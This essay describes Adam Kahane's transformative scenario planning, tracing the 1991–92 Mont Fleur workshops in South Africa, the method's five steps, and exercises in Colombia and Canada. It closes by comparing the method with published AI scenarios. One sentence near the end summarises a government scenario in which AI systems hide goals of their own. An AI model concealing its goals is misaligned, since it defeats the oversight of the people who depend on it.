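# Adam Kahane's transformative scenario planning and its use in AI governance

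## The Mont Fleur exercise in South Africa, 1991–92

In transformative scenario planning, people who distrust or oppose one another write several stories together about what could happen to a situation they share, then decide what to do about it. Adam Kahane, a facilitator who had headed a scenario team at the oil company Shell, described the method's five steps in a 2012 book. The method grew out of a series of workshops in 1991 and 1992 at Mont Fleur, a conference centre outside Cape Town, while South Africa was negotiating the end of apartheid. Much of its reputation still rests on that exercise. Anyone considering the method for artificial intelligence, where companies, governments and critics also share a situation that none of them controls, has reason to ask what happened at Mont Fleur and how much difference it made.

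### Scenarios before Mont Fleur

In this usage, a scenario is a story about what could happen, while a forecast concerns what will happen and a plan or vision concerns what should. The Mont Fleur team told South African newspaper readers in a 1992 supplement that scenarios "do not predict what will happen but identify what may happen." Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* reprints the supplement with a later introduction by Kahane. Planners write scenarios in sets, and each must be internally consistent and start from a credible reading of present trends.

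Scenario planning came to South Africa from Shell. Ilbury (2025) recounts in *Beyond the State* that oil had cost between one and three dollars a barrel for sixty years, and that Shell's planning model assumed this would continue. In 1972 Pierre Wack, a French planning manager at Shell, wrote a set of stories that included an unprecedented interruption of the world's oil supply. One came in 1973, and Shell recognised it quickly. In *La planificación transformadora por escenarios*, the Spanish edition of his 2012 book, Kahane (2016) says this speed helped Shell rise from the weakest of the seven big international oil companies to one of the strongest. He calls Shell's practice adaptive scenario planning, in which managers accept that they do not control the outside world, imagine several versions of it, and prepare the company for each. In 1990 Joseph Jaworski, the new head of scenarios at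 Shell, argued that the company should also use its scenarios to help shape the future. This went against the rule that scenarios must be neutral and objective, and Kahane, who worked in the department, was torn.

By then Anglo American, a mining company that accounted for roughly 54 per cent of the value of the Johannesburg stock exchange, had brought the method into South African politics. Its executives had lost faith in their metal price forecasts and hired Wack, who had left Shell, as a consultant. A team under Clem Sunter, an Anglo American executive, described two possible futures for the country. On the "High Road", South Africans negotiated a settlement, sanctions stayed light, government became smaller and less centralised, and growth approached 10 per cent a year by the mid-1990s. On the "Low Road", the state tightened its control, sanctions increased, and the country declined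 through conflict towards a "waste land".

Sunter first presented the two roads publicly in June 1986, at a conference hosted by Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the leader of the Zulu-based Inkatha movement. About 230 talks followed, to between 25,000 and 30,000 people. Sunter briefed President P. W. Botha's cabinet and discussed the scenarios with Nelson Mandela in prison. Roelf Meyer, then a deputy minister and later the government's representative in the negotiations with the African National Congress (ANC), told Ilbury that the scenarios were among the most important causes of his change of mind. Ilbury is not a detached observer, since he has written a book with Sunter, but Sunter himself has always denied that the scenarios triggered the transition.

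Galer (2004), in *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, distinguishes scenarios for a country from those for a company. A company writes scenarios about surroundings over which it has little control and works out its options afterwards. Scenarios for a country already contain options, because the country can act to bring about one future and avoid another. The High Road was therefore both a possible future and a recommendation.

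### The team and its workshops

In February 1990 Botha's successor, F. W. de Klerk, announced that he would free Mandela, open talks on a political transition, and legalise the ANC, the more radical Pan Africanist Congress (PAC) and other banned organisations. The first election open to all races came in April 1994. In between, negotiations advanced and broke down, political violence continued, and South Africans set up dozens of forums in which parties, unions, businesses and officials argued about housing, education, the economy and the constitution. Mont Fleur was the only one of these forums that used scenarios.

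The Mont Fleur exercise began in mid-1991 with a request for a conference on South Africa's economic future. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, had been offered German money to organise it. He had watched delegates at such events repeat their stated positions, Dale Williams writes on the South African blog site Thought Leader, and he wanted to try something else. He and Vincent Maphai, head of political science at the same university, planned an opposition response to the scenarios that big business had sponsored. The working title described it as an alternative exercise from the left. The Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German social democratic foundation, was the main funder, and a Swiss development agency contributed.

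Le Roux asked Kahane to run the meetings. Kahane advised him to invite some awkward dissenters, as Shell did when it wanted its planners to look at things afresh. The organisers went further and recruited 22 people from many parts of the emerging society. Four were ANC officials, among them Trevor Manuel, the head of its economic department, and his deputy, Tito Mboweni. The others included Mosebyane Malatsi, an economist for the PAC, Johann Liebenberg, an executive of the Chamber of Mines, and other businessmen, trade unionists, academics and community activists. All came in a personal capacity, and they named the scenarios after the venue so that no institution would own them. Kahane later classed the exercise as "Track Two", informal talks among influential people held separately from official, or "Track One", negotiations.

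Some participants had been enemies. In 1987 Howard Gabriels, then a leader of the mineworkers' union, had helped bring 340,000 miners out on a strike in which 15 workers died and more than 300 were seriously injured. Liebenberg had negotiated against the union. At Mont Fleur the two men worked in the same room, and Gabriels said afterwards that each came to see the world from the other's point of view. In one small group, Malatsi described the government as illegitimate and racist, and Liebenberg calmly wrote this on the flip chart, checking that he had the wording right.

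The team held three-day workshops in September 1991, November 1991 and March 1992, and did research and consulted others in between. It first agreed that South Africa was in a political, economic and social crisis, with each part making the others worse, and that the problems would probably become insoluble within the decade unless the trends of the previous 10 to 15 years reversed. Members then proposed about 30 stories of where the country might go, including revolution, right-wing revolt and a free-market utopia. Manuel offered one on the Chilean model called "Growth through Repression", a play on the ANC's slogan "Growth through Redistribution". The team cut the 30 stories to nine by testing them for plausibility and internal consistency. It had four by the end of the second workshop and refined them in the third.

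A story had to persuade the other participants that it could happen. Malatsi told one in which the Chinese army helped the liberation forces defeat the South African government. Kahane recalls that as soon as Malatsi had told it, he saw that it could not happen. He sat down, and nobody raised the story again, so no opponent had to argue that a Chinese invasion would be bad.

### Three choices, four stories

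The four remaining stories follow from the answers to three successive questions. Will the negotiations produce a settlement? If so, will the transition be rapid and decisive? If it is, will the new government's policies be sustainable? A "no" to any of them leads to one of three bad futures, and three "yes" answers lead to the fourth story.

*Ostrich* describes a future without a settlement. Foreign governments become more tolerant of white South Africa, the government hardens its position, and talks collapse. The government then forms a "moderate alliance" that the liberation movements reject, and the country goes through resistance, repression and economic stagnation until the parties resume negotiations in worse conditions. The team put this scenario together ten days after white voters backed reform by a large majority in a referendum, when most observers expected an interim government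 within months. By the time the supplement came out, negotiations had stalled and readers could recognise parts of the scenario in current events.

In *Lame Duck*, the parties reach a settlement, but each side's fears lead to vetoes, sunset clauses and a compulsory coalition that lasts most of the decade. The coalition can do only what all its members accept. The team argued that even a competent coalition would fail, because investors would hold back until they knew what kind of government would follow it. Business wanted a long transition for the sake of confidence, but it would create uncertainty.

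In *Icarus*, a popular government that is free to act tries to correct the inequalities of apartheid at once. It spends heavily and imposes price and exchange controls. For a year or two growth is spectacular and living standards rise. Then the budget deficit passes 10 per cent, the currency falls, prices soar and the economy collapses. The people the programme was meant to help end up poorer than they were at the start, and the country is left open to authoritarian rule. The team drew on Latin American experience and quoted a Nicaraguan minister and a former prime minister of Jamaica, who both admitted they had attempted too much.

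*Flight of the Flamingos* is named for the way flamingos take off slowly and fly together. A decisive settlement leads to a government that stays within its economic limits, targets its social spending and wins the confidence of business. Growth starts low but averages close to 5 per cent a year over the decade. The incomes of the poorer classes rise by 6 to 9 per cent a year and those of the better-off by 1 to 3 per cent, mostly because formal employment expands.

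The team acknowledged that it could not say which compromises a settlement needed and which would produce a Lame Duck, or how much social spending the country could afford before it crashed, as in Icarus. Members also disagreed about where Flight of the Flamingos would lead, with some expecting a later move to the left and others a freer market. The rule had been to talk only about what could happen, but three of the stories were warnings and the fourth expressed a hope. Kahane describes the fourth as a vision of a better future, on which the members had not expected to agree.

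### What the exercise changed

The scenarios appeared in mid-1992 as an insert in a national weekly, together with a 30-minute video. Kahane's introduction to the reprint says that the insert had 14 pages and that the scenarios were presented to more than fifty groups. His consulting firm, Reos Partners, repeats these figures in *Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2005), but his 2012 book gives 16 pages and more than 100 organisations. People began to use the scenarios' language in public. De Klerk told an audience that he was not an ostrich, a preacher urged his congregation towards the flamingo scenario, and a caller to a rural radio station worried about a lame duck.

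The strongest claim of political influence concerns the PAC, which was still committed to armed struggle. When le Roux and Malatsi presented the scenarios to its national executive, Malatsi told his colleagues that their own economic policy would push the country towards Icarus. One of them asked why the team had not included a successful revolution. Malatsi replied that he had tried but could not tell a convincing story of one within ten years. He offered to take any version they could supply to the team, but nobody had one. A full day of debate on strategy followed, and the party later gave up the armed struggle, entered the election and revised its economic policy. Le Roux thought their failure to produce such a story was crucial. Malatsi said more cautiously that Mont Fleur had influenced the changes directly or indirectly. The 1992 supplement lists the PAC executive among the audiences,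 but Malatsi dates the policy changes to a conference in September 1993. The party was also under pressure from the negotiations to choose during the intervening year or more. The briefing may well have advanced the debate, but these recollections do not establish whether the party would have stayed out of the election without it.

*Icarus* was the important story for the ANC, whose supporters expected a new government to borrow and spend to repair the damage of apartheid. At a meeting of the party's national executive that included Mandela, Joe Slovo, who led the Communist Party, pointed to the failure of socialist programmes in the Soviet Union and argued that the story's warning deserved serious attention. After 1994 the ANC's fiscal discipline in government surprised many observers. Mboweni, on becoming governor of the central bank in 1999, assured bankers that "we are not Icarus". Manuel,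 who was finance minister for thirteen years, said the route from Mont Fleur to the government's economic programme was "not a straight line", but that a fair amount of the policy did go back to Mont Fleur.

After the team presented its work to some cabinet ministers, Derek Keys, the minister of economic affairs, mentioned that he had slides in his car from a briefing he had given the cabinet on the state of the economy. The team asked to see them and learned that the country was much poorer than they had supposed. Manuel discussed the figures with Mandela, who told a Johannesburg newspaper in September 1992 that he feared a democratic government might inherit an economy beyond repair. Williams tells this story on Thought Leader, drawing on research by Nick Segal. Manuel also remembered the talks with Keys as profound, because the group was trying to understand *Icarus*. If this account is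 right, a good part of the exercise's effect came from a contact it made possible and from the government's own figures. The *Icarus* story gave Manuel a reason to pay attention to those figures.

Kahane also cites real economic growth, which averaged about 1 per cent a year between 1984 and 1994 and 3 per cent between 1994 and 2004. He attributes the improvement to the new government's discipline. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because almost any peaceful settlement would have raised growth after a decade of sanctions, states of emergency and something close to civil war. Three per cent is also well short of the 5 per cent in the team's *Flamingos* scenario. In that scenario the poor gained fastest, but Ashwin Desai, a critic whom Galer cites, maintains that the policies of these years left the poorest 40 per cent of households worse off. Akanimo Akpan, a consultant at Kahane's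 own firm, conceded in the Mail & Guardian's *Lessons from the Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2024) that South Africans will never agree on which of the four scenarios came about.

Other factors also pushed the ANC towards fiscal restraint. In his book, Kahane grants that the argument for restraint prevailed partly because it fitted the global economic consensus at the time, and partly because Manuel and Mboweni held powerful posts for so long. The ANC also heard the same advice from a bank and an insurer, Nedcor and Old Mutual, whose own scenarios ranked populism as the worst option. By June 1992 they had shown these scenarios to some 45,000 people, including members of the ANC executive. Mont Fleur added a warning from a team that included some of the left's most influential economists. Segal (2007), in *Breaking the mould*, treats the scenario exercises of 1985 to 1992 as one set of influences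 among many on the transition and on ANC economic thinking.

The forums make it harder to credit the scenario method in particular, because they also brought opponents together and built acquaintance and trust, nearly all of them without scenarios. Kahane wrote in his introduction that the connections formed at Mont Fleur were standard for the period. The fullest study of the project's influence, "The Footprints of Mont Fleur" by Glennifer Gillespie, relied mainly on interviews with participants. According to Galer, it concluded that one could call the project a spectacular success, and equally that such dialogues were a typically South African experience. Galer, a former scenario planner who had reason to be sympathetic, left the question of effect open. Participants who later rose to high office can describe well what they felt and learned, but they are much less reliable on what would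 have happened had they not taken part.

Kahane regretted in the introduction that the project had not included the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in the transition, and thought this had weakened the exercise. The omission is odd, given that Inkatha's leader had provided the platform from which Sunter launched the High Road. The published list of participants also has no office-holder from the governing National Party; the closest is a businessman who sat on the president's economic advisory council. Seven of the 22 participants had ties to le Roux's university. The team was remarkably mixed for South Africa in 1991, but it leaned towards the opposition, as its working title suggests, and it did not include the groups most likely to wreck a settlement.

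The left complained that the exercise was too friendly to business. In December 1992 David Schmidt, a regional director of the democracy institute Idasa, wrote *Mont Fleur revisited*, a satire set on an imaginary television programme. One panellist describes all the big scenario presentations as "pure medieval morality play", with a hell, a heaven and several purgatories in between. The panel agrees that people remembered the hell and that this was why the shows worked. Patrick Bond, a political economist, was angrier. In a 1993 article called "Scenario Plundering", which Galer quotes, he accused the scenario planners of picking participants who wanted a deal and of avoiding the problems that would be hardest to solve. Galer replies that scenarios serve to start a conversation and build a common language, whatever the quality of the analysis behind them. That answers the complaint about shallowness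 but not the charge that the conversation steered people towards one conclusion.

That charge is central to Bond's later account, in *Social Contract Scenarios*, a chapter of his book *Elite Transition*. He calls Mont Fleur a contest "rigged from the start". In his view, nobody took the flamingos seriously, because a future in which rich and poor both gain had no conflict in it. He argues that the real purpose was to discredit *Icarus*, and with it the principle of growth through redistribution. Kahane also thinks that *Icarus* had the greatest impact and that it directly challenged ANC orthodoxy, but he and Bond disagree about whether the orthodoxy deserved it. In the team's defence, left-wing members helped to write the story and had their own reasons for accepting it. Rob Davies, an economist who later became trade minister, argued in 1992 that *Flamingos* could gradually shift the balance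 of forces and prepare the ground for the deeper changes that socialists wanted. But the team had admitted that it did not know how much spending would cause the crash, so *Icarus* could justify caution in general without showing that any particular budget was too large. The supplement mentions that several members favoured more radical redistribution, but none of its four stories shows such a programme succeeding.

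## How the method works: when to use it and its five steps

After Mont Fleur, Kahane was unsure whether anyone could repeat it outside South Africa. He ran similar exercises in other countries over the next twenty years, and in his 2012 book he explained when the method is worth trying and how to use it.

### When to use it

Kahane gives three conditions for using the method. The people involved must find their situation unacceptable, unstable or unsustainable, so that they cannot or will not carry on as before, adapt or leave. They must be unable to change it alone or with only their friends and colleagues, because the system has too many actors and interdependencies for any one organisation to control, however much money or authority it has. And they must be too polarised to tackle it directly. They disagree about the solution and even the problem, and may agree only that something is wrong,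 each for different reasons. If one side tries to impose its answer, the others hold their positions more firmly.

These conditions rule out many uses. A group that can get its way on its own doesn't need the method, and a group that can live with what is coming can use Shell's adaptive scenario planning instead. The method also isn't meant for selling a finished proposal or bargaining between several. Kahane's everyday example of a case that suits it is a town where parents, teachers, pupils and administrators have quarrelled about the schools for so long that they can't just sit down and act together.

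The book's conditions describe a situation, but an earlier list concerns the people in it. Kahane drew that list from Mont Fleur in his introduction to the Global Business Network reprint. First, the time must be right, meaning that public leaders are ready to talk to one another about the future. The conveners, who start the exercise and invite the team, need broad respect, and others must see them as advocates of the process rather than of an outcome. The exercise must be Track Two, meaning separate from formal negotiations. Team members should be open-minded and influential in their own communities, but they need not hold office or formally represent anyone. Together they should be representative enough that everyone with a stake can find their view on the team.

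The requirements on the team can be hard to meet together. Kahane explains "open-minded" as, in particular, "not fundamentalist", but in a bitter conflict some of the important perspectives may belong to fundamentalists. Leaving them out makes the workshops easier but the team less representative. A situation can also meet the book's three conditions long before its leaders are ready to talk, so a convener should check the team requirements as well as the conditions.

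### The five steps

The method has three ingredients. The first is a whole-system team, with members from all the important sides of the situation, including opponents. The second is what Kahane calls a strong container, a setting safe enough for members to meet opponents without looking like traitors to their own side, but with enough friction to make them work. The third is a disciplined process for writing the stories. Kahane recommends 5 to 10 conveners, a team of 25 to 35 that includes them, and three or four workshops of three to four days each over four to eight months. Action takes at least another four to eight months. These are rules of thumb, and team sizes have varied. The Mont Fleur team was smaller, and a later one in Zimbabwe had 40 members.

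The first step is to convene the team. Someone who dislikes where a situation is heading finds allies in other parts of the system, and together they draft a purpose and a budget, look for money, and approach possible members one at a time. Staff then interview each member in depth and write a summary that quotes people without naming them. In Zimbabwe, where six conveners began work in 2010, the interviews took three hours each. The organisers had meant to send the summary out in advance, but they held it back until the first workshop because they feared it would put some members off coming. When members read it, they discovered that none of them was happy with the state of the country. By the end of this step, the conveners should have a team, funds and an initial idea of where the members differ.

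The hardest choice is what to do about powerful people who are content with things as they are, because they have the least reason to come. The conveners can try to make the exercise look less threatening, or they can start without these people and judge whether an incomplete team could still have influence. In Zimbabwe, most politicians at first distrusted a cross-party meeting without a script, and many joined only as the workshops went on. Failure at this stage is easy to see because the exercise never starts, and half of the projects Kahane had been involved in ended this way. For example, in 2007 the Aboriginal leader Patrick Dodson proposed a national scenario dialogue on relations between Aboriginal and other Australians. Enthusiasm came and went, and the organisers eventually dropped the idea in favour of other efforts, including an official panel, co-chaired by Dodson, on recognising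 Indigenous people in the constitution.

Next the team observes what is happening. It starts with the interview summary and its members' conflicting accounts of the past and present, then adds papers, visits and conversations with "resource persons", outside specialists who help the team with its own questions instead of lecturing it. Members look for driving forces, where a small change would have large effects, and try to move from single events to patterns and then to underlying structures such as laws, habits and the distribution of power. They finish with a list of certainties, which will appear in every scenario, and a list of uncertainties, each with its two extremes, which will differ between scenarios.

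Visión Guatemala began in 1998, after a civil war that had killed more than 200,000 people, and spent its first two workshops on this step. Members took an hour's walk with whoever seemed most unlike them, listened to historians who disagreed about how the country had reached its current state, and visited an indigenous cooperative that was more sophisticated than most of the capital's elite had imagined. Elena Díez Pinto, the project's director, had worried that Guatemalans were so courteous that they would say yes while thinking no and never reach the real issues. When this step fails, the talk is pleasant, nobody learns anything, and the scenarios that follow are obvious. The convener's main choice is how much to control. Kahane's rule is that the team alone, without the organisers, funders or facilitators, decides what to discuss, with whom, and what to conclude.

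In the third step the team constructs its stories, which should be relevant, challenging, plausible and clear. Kahane wants no more than four, because people cannot remember or use more. The team's main choice is which of two methods to use. In the deductive method, it picks two important, hard-to-predict uncertainties, at least one of which it can hope to influence, and crosses them to get four combinations. The Zimbabweans asked whether the people would be poor or well off, and whether leaders would connect with them or not. They named the story of prosperity under leaders who had lost touch *Stimela*, the Ndebele word for a locomotive, which follows its rails without detours. They named the story of poverty under such leaders *The Vulture State*.

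In the inductive method, the team makes a long list of stories and cuts it down, as the Mont Fleur team did. Leaders of the ruling parties of northern and southern Sudan, along with others, used this method at a single four-day workshop before the south's 2011 referendum on secession. Think tanks had already published the four obvious scenarios, which combined war or peace with unity or secession. The participants kept two familiar stories, peaceful coexistence and all-out war, and added two new ones. One was years of muddling through, for which nobody had prepared. The other was an emergency bypass of the existing peace agreement to prevent a return to war. People who had spent years trying to implement the agreement regarded this idea as sacrilege. Kahane finds the deductive method more direct and the inductive one more creative. With either method, the step has failed if no team member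 has to think twice about any of the stories.

In the fourth step, discovering what can and must be done, members first suppose that one scenario has come true, whether they like it or not. They ask what opportunities and threats it would bring and which of their strengths and weaknesses would matter, and they repeat this for each scenario. Then they look at all the scenarios together, say which futures they want, and ask how their own conduct contributes to the ones they do not want. Kahane keeps the first set of questions, which are about adapting, because a team that thinks only about changing the future may overrate its influence and be unprepared.

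This produces intentions, some for joint action, some for separate action and some that conflict. The convener has to decide how much agreement to press for. In South Africa's Dinokeng exercise of 2008–09, members agreed that citizens and leaders in every sector had to re-engage with the country's problems. They disagreed about whether an interventionist state (*Walk Behind*) would do worse than an enabling state with active citizens (*Walk Together*), and about whether to endorse any scenario at all. This did not trouble Kahane, who considers complete agreement unnecessary and even undesirable. It is a worse sign than disagreement if the conclusion is so mild that every member could have signed it before the exercise.

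The last step, acting to transform the system, is the hardest to plan. Members use their conclusions and new contacts either to carry out a joint plan or to act separately when they return to their organisations. The convener decides how far to organise this and how much staff and contact to maintain. The result may be a campaign, a policy, a new institution or nothing. The Dinokeng team gave more than 100 workshops, distributed 20,000 copies of its report and held six television debates with 500,000 viewers. Mamphela Ramphele, who led the conveners, nevertheless said in 2012 that South Africans' failure to embrace the scenarios had frustrated her greatly. Failure at this step is slow and easy to miss, because counts of copies and viewers measure only how many people had a chance to hear the stories.

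ETHOS's *From Futures “Thinking” to Futures “Doing”* (2014), a review from Singapore's Civil Service College, judged that the first three steps would be familiar to anyone who had done a scenario exercise, but that the fifth would be new to many planners. The reviewer wanted more on how to overcome the difficulties, including participants' fears. This complaint is fair, because Kahane's instructions are detailed up to the writing of the stories but much less so on what members should do when their own organisations refuse to act.

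### Why opponents can discuss what could happen

People who state a position have to defend it, often with their own side watching. Members of a scenario team instead discuss whether a story could happen, which they can argue about with facts and logic without giving anything up. Telling a story doesn't commit them to anything, so they can also raise subjects that are taboo on their own side. No member can claim authority over the future, because nobody knows it. Kahane told the magazine Solutions that this shift from "should" to "could" was "the trick". At the founding meeting of a Colombian exercise, a guerrilla asked by telephone whether the group would have to accept a ceasefire before taking part. Kahane answered that the exercise was not a negotiation and that the only condition was a willingness to talk and listen.

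The team's values still influence which stories it keeps, however. It keeps three or four out of dozens, and Kahane tells it to keep the most useful, which means judging what other people ought to be thinking about. Critics of Mont Fleur attacked it on these grounds. A team may choose even a perfectly plausible story for its lesson.

Kahane's theory of how such talk produces change has four parts. Writing the stories gives members a shared understanding of the situation and their own part in it. Working together builds trust between people on different sides. Understanding and trust change what members intend to do. These new intentions lead to new actions, first by the members and then by their organisations and others they influence. He thinks the relationships are often the most important and lasting result. Gonzalo de Villa, a university rector in the Guatemalan exercise, compared the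 scenarios to the shells that some South Sea islanders made dangerous voyages to exchange. The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski had found that the shells were a pretext for more important business. Kahane made a similar point when he told Solutions that people could have sketched the Mont Fleur scenarios on a napkin, and that the breakthrough lay in who had developed and owned them.

The method is weakest at turning intention into action. Kees van der Heijden, who taught Kahane at Shell, observes in the foreword to the 2012 book that scenario planners gain new insights and then go back to their jobs, where the old logic takes over. Kahane conceded to Solutions that people had been telling a new story about the climate for decades, and that hearing and understanding it had not been enough. In Wild Culture's *Adam Kahane on Collaborating with the Enemy* (2026), an interview recorded in 2019,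 he argued that it makes no sense to ask how to get people to act, because leaders act all day long, but that an exercise can help them act with a better sense of the whole and of one another. This claim is more modest but harder to test, since almost anything a former participant does later could count as an effect.

### Reflection and action

In his introduction to the Global Business Network reprint, Kahane wrote that scenario work gets its power from being an exercise in reflection and imagination with no direct link to action. A group could afterwards create a vision and then plan what to do, but it had to keep these processes "carefully insulated from one another." The 2012 book, however, makes deciding and acting the last two steps of the method.

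Kahane's five steps still keep scenario writing apart from decisions, but as stages of one exercise rather than as separate exercises, so the change is smaller than it looks. Members don't say which futures they prefer until the fourth step, and they take no public action until the fifth. However, they now know from the first day that decisions will follow, which is likely to affect how they write the scenarios.

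Keeping scenario writing separate from action makes it easier for opponents to take part. They can tell their own side that they have agreed to nothing, and they have little reason to fight over a story that nobody will ask them to act on. But the exercise may produce an interesting report and nothing more. Making action part of the exercise gives busy people a reason to spend ten days on it. But a member who expects the team to choose a direction in the fourth month has a reason to start bargaining in the second, by keeping unwelcome stories out or making them end badly. People who answer to a party or a company may also stay away.

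Practice since then has varied. Reos Partners' *What is the transformative scenarios approach?* condenses the method into three phases (convening, construction, and communication and engagement). The last phase is limited to identifying actions, spreading the scenarios and holding dialogues about them. In Méxicos Posibles ("Possible Mexicos"), which Kahane described to Wild Culture, reflection came first and action later. About a hundred people, from indigenous leaders to army officers and chief executives, took part in ten meetings over four years. The group spent the first two years considering what was happening and what could happen. An education project followed, with a mostly new team.

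Kahane now puts more emphasis on action. In *Seven everyday habits for transforming systems*, an excerpt from his 2025 book *Everyday Habits for Transforming Systems* published by Corporate Knights, he argues that changing a complex system requires "learning through doing, not just thinking and then doing." People should try things that may not work, watch the results and adjust. The five steps, by contrast, place understanding months before action. If people also come to understand a system by acting on it, a convener would want small joint trials early on, though this would mean giving up some of the protection that lets opponents talk freely. According to a review by Gimian and Donnelly (2025), *His Failures Have Served Us Well*, the book's seven habits distil the insights of hundreds of practitioners. The habits are therefore based on experience, and nobody has yet tested them against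 the five steps.

### Destino Colombia and a Canadian failure

In 1995 Manuel José Carvajal, a Colombian businessman, read about Mont Fleur and tried to organise something similar. He was about to give up when he spoke to Juan Manuel Santos, a journalist turned politician who had had the same idea. Kahane recounts that the two arranged a large meeting, after which Santos stepped back because he was too partisan to convene the project. A more neutral committee chose the team for Destino Colombia. It invited guerrillas, paramilitaries, soldiers, business people, trade unionists, peasants and young people, but no drug traffickers and nobody from the government of President Ernesto Samper, whose campaign was widely thought to have taken traffickers' money. Carvajal later considered this attempt to avoid association with corruption a mistake, because the government ignored the work until Samper's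 term ended.

The team met three times over four months in 1997, for ten days in all, at an old farm outside Medellín. Two guerrilla armies judged the journey too dangerous, so four of their members took part by telephone, three from a maximum-security prison and one from exile in Costa Rica. Some people were afraid even to walk near the speakerphones, and the guerrillas promised not to kill anyone for anything said in the meetings. As the fear eased, a landowner told the team that he did not trust the guerrillas at all and that the best hope for peace was to step up the war against them.

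That became one of the four scenarios, *Everyone March!*, in which a public tired of violence backs a government that crushes the guerrillas. In *We'll See When Dawn Breaks*, Colombians let their problems drift into chaos. *A Bird in the Hand* describes a negotiated compromise, and *Unity Is Strength* describes a change from below towards respect and cooperation.

The team published its stories in all the main newspapers and showed a video on national television, but Kahane saw no sign that they had a lasting influence. The political scientist Angelika Rettberg evaluated the exercise in a 2006 study, *Destino Colombia*, and found that it had fostered dialogue and trust. In a passage Kahane quotes, she concluded that it had affected participants' attitudes more than their professional lives or public policy. One change of attitude may have saved the life of Jaime Caicedo, the head of the Communist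 Party. He had spent an evening at the farm drinking and playing the guitar with Iván Duque, a paramilitary commander (not the later president of that name). Many years later, Kahane heard that Duque had talked his own chief out of having Caicedo killed by arguing that he and Caicedo had been on the team together.

Larger claims about the scenarios' influence came later. In 2007 Antanas Mockus, a former mayor of Bogotá, told Kahane that Colombia had been working its way through the scenarios. President Andrés Pastrana had tried to negotiate and failed, and President Álvaro Uribe had then turned to force. Mockus suspected that some business people and landowners had chosen *Everyone March!* as the best option and proposed it to Uribe as a programme. If he was right, the exercise influenced policy through people who used a possible future as a plan. In 2012 Santos, by then president, called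 the scenarios prophetic and said that his policy of national unity was bringing the fourth one about. His praise is weak evidence that the exercise affected events, because he had helped to start it and was presenting his government as its successful outcome. The four scenarios were also broad enough, covering drift, a deal, a war and a reconciliation, to fit much of what a country in Colombia's position might do.

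The Canadian exercise, Scenarios for the Future, faced none of these dangers and achieved less. It began in 1996, a year after Quebec voters had rejected independence by about one percentage point, and it included people from both camps. The preparation was thorough, with 15 articles, ten resource people and a 135-page transcript of one workshop. But many members were comfortable with the country's direction and wary of new stories, and the staff proceeded so cautiously that the team needed a fifth workshop. The team built its scenarios on whether society and the economy would adapt quickly or slowly to global change, and whether the system of government would evolve or break sharply with the past. It concluded that the speed of adaptation mattered more than the form of political change. Kahane calls this timid. The team presented the scenarios at a national conference, and as far as he knows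 nobody used them again.

At the first workshop, one of the organisers said their greatest fear was that people would repeat what they had often said before and play their usual roles, and Kahane writes that they did. His account also suggests that the first of his three conditions was missing, since comfortable members do not find their situation unacceptable, unstable or unsustainable. The conveners could have learned this from interviews before the first workshop.

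Most of what is known about these exercises comes from the people who ran them, and Rettberg's study is a rare exception. The United Nations Development Programme published histories of the Guatemalan and Colombian projects in 2004. Díez Pinto, who had directed the Guatemalan project and later worked with Kahane at Reos Partners, wrote its history and co-wrote the Colombian one. Reos Partners credits its later projects, such as one on Brazilian schools and one on Australian bushfires, with better relationships and greater confidence, but gives no measurements. In the article *Transformative scenario planning*, Kahane (2012) reports that some teams changed their situation and others failed. None of these accounts compares a scenario exercise with another way of bringing the same opponents together, so they cannot separate the effect of the stories from the effect of spending ten days together.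 Kahane admits that after twenty years he does not know for certain which of his projects succeeded.

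## How it differs from scenarios that forecast AI

Several detailed AI scenarios appeared in 2025 and 2026. Specialists wrote them and then published them for other people to use or dispute, whereas Kahane has the people who disagree write the scenarios. The AI scenarios look alike because most of them tell stories about powerful AI and give dates for the events, but some are predictions and others describe what should or could happen. A reader who confuses these may judge a scenario by the wrong test, for example by faulting a policy exercise because it did not come true.

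### A forecast and a recommendation

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a forecasting-style scenario. It is a detailed story that its authors offer as likely and open to checking against events. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at every task. Its authors called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". At the time, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level general AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

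Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content of *AI 2027* with three colleagues, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They worked one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Later they added a more hopeful ending that starts with roughly the same premises. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the text, and more than 100 people commented on it. The reviewers thanked on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page include Gary Marcus, a sceptic of short timelines. But reviewers only gave advice and did not have to accept the result.

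In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Under the deal, as Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training stronger systems under a shared limit. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most able humans and use those systems to work on making later ones safe.

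Plan A still contains forecasts. Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as the authors would expect, including by trying to thwart the plan. Because the American decisions are recommendations but the Chinese responses are predictions, a reader can like the deal and still doubt that China would sign it. Alexander wants people to treat the plan as a minimum standard and ask whether a politician's AI proposal would lead to an outcome as good. In Axios' *First look* report on the plan, Kokotajlo said it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that would probably not listen.

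### Sets of possible futures

In June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five stories for civil servants. It updates a set from 2023, to which more than 70 experts contributed ideas. For the 2023 set, GO-Science staff chose five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent and implausible ones, and the experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose five. The new edition adds worker displacement as a sixth uncertainty and rewrites the stories. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the systems hide goals of their own.

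GO-Science does not estimate how likely each story is. It also leaves out any response by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see how it would fare in each future. This is adaptive scenario planning of the kind Shell practised, with a government in place of the company. The dates only make the stories concrete, so the 2028 market correction in *Slow Burn* is not a forecast.

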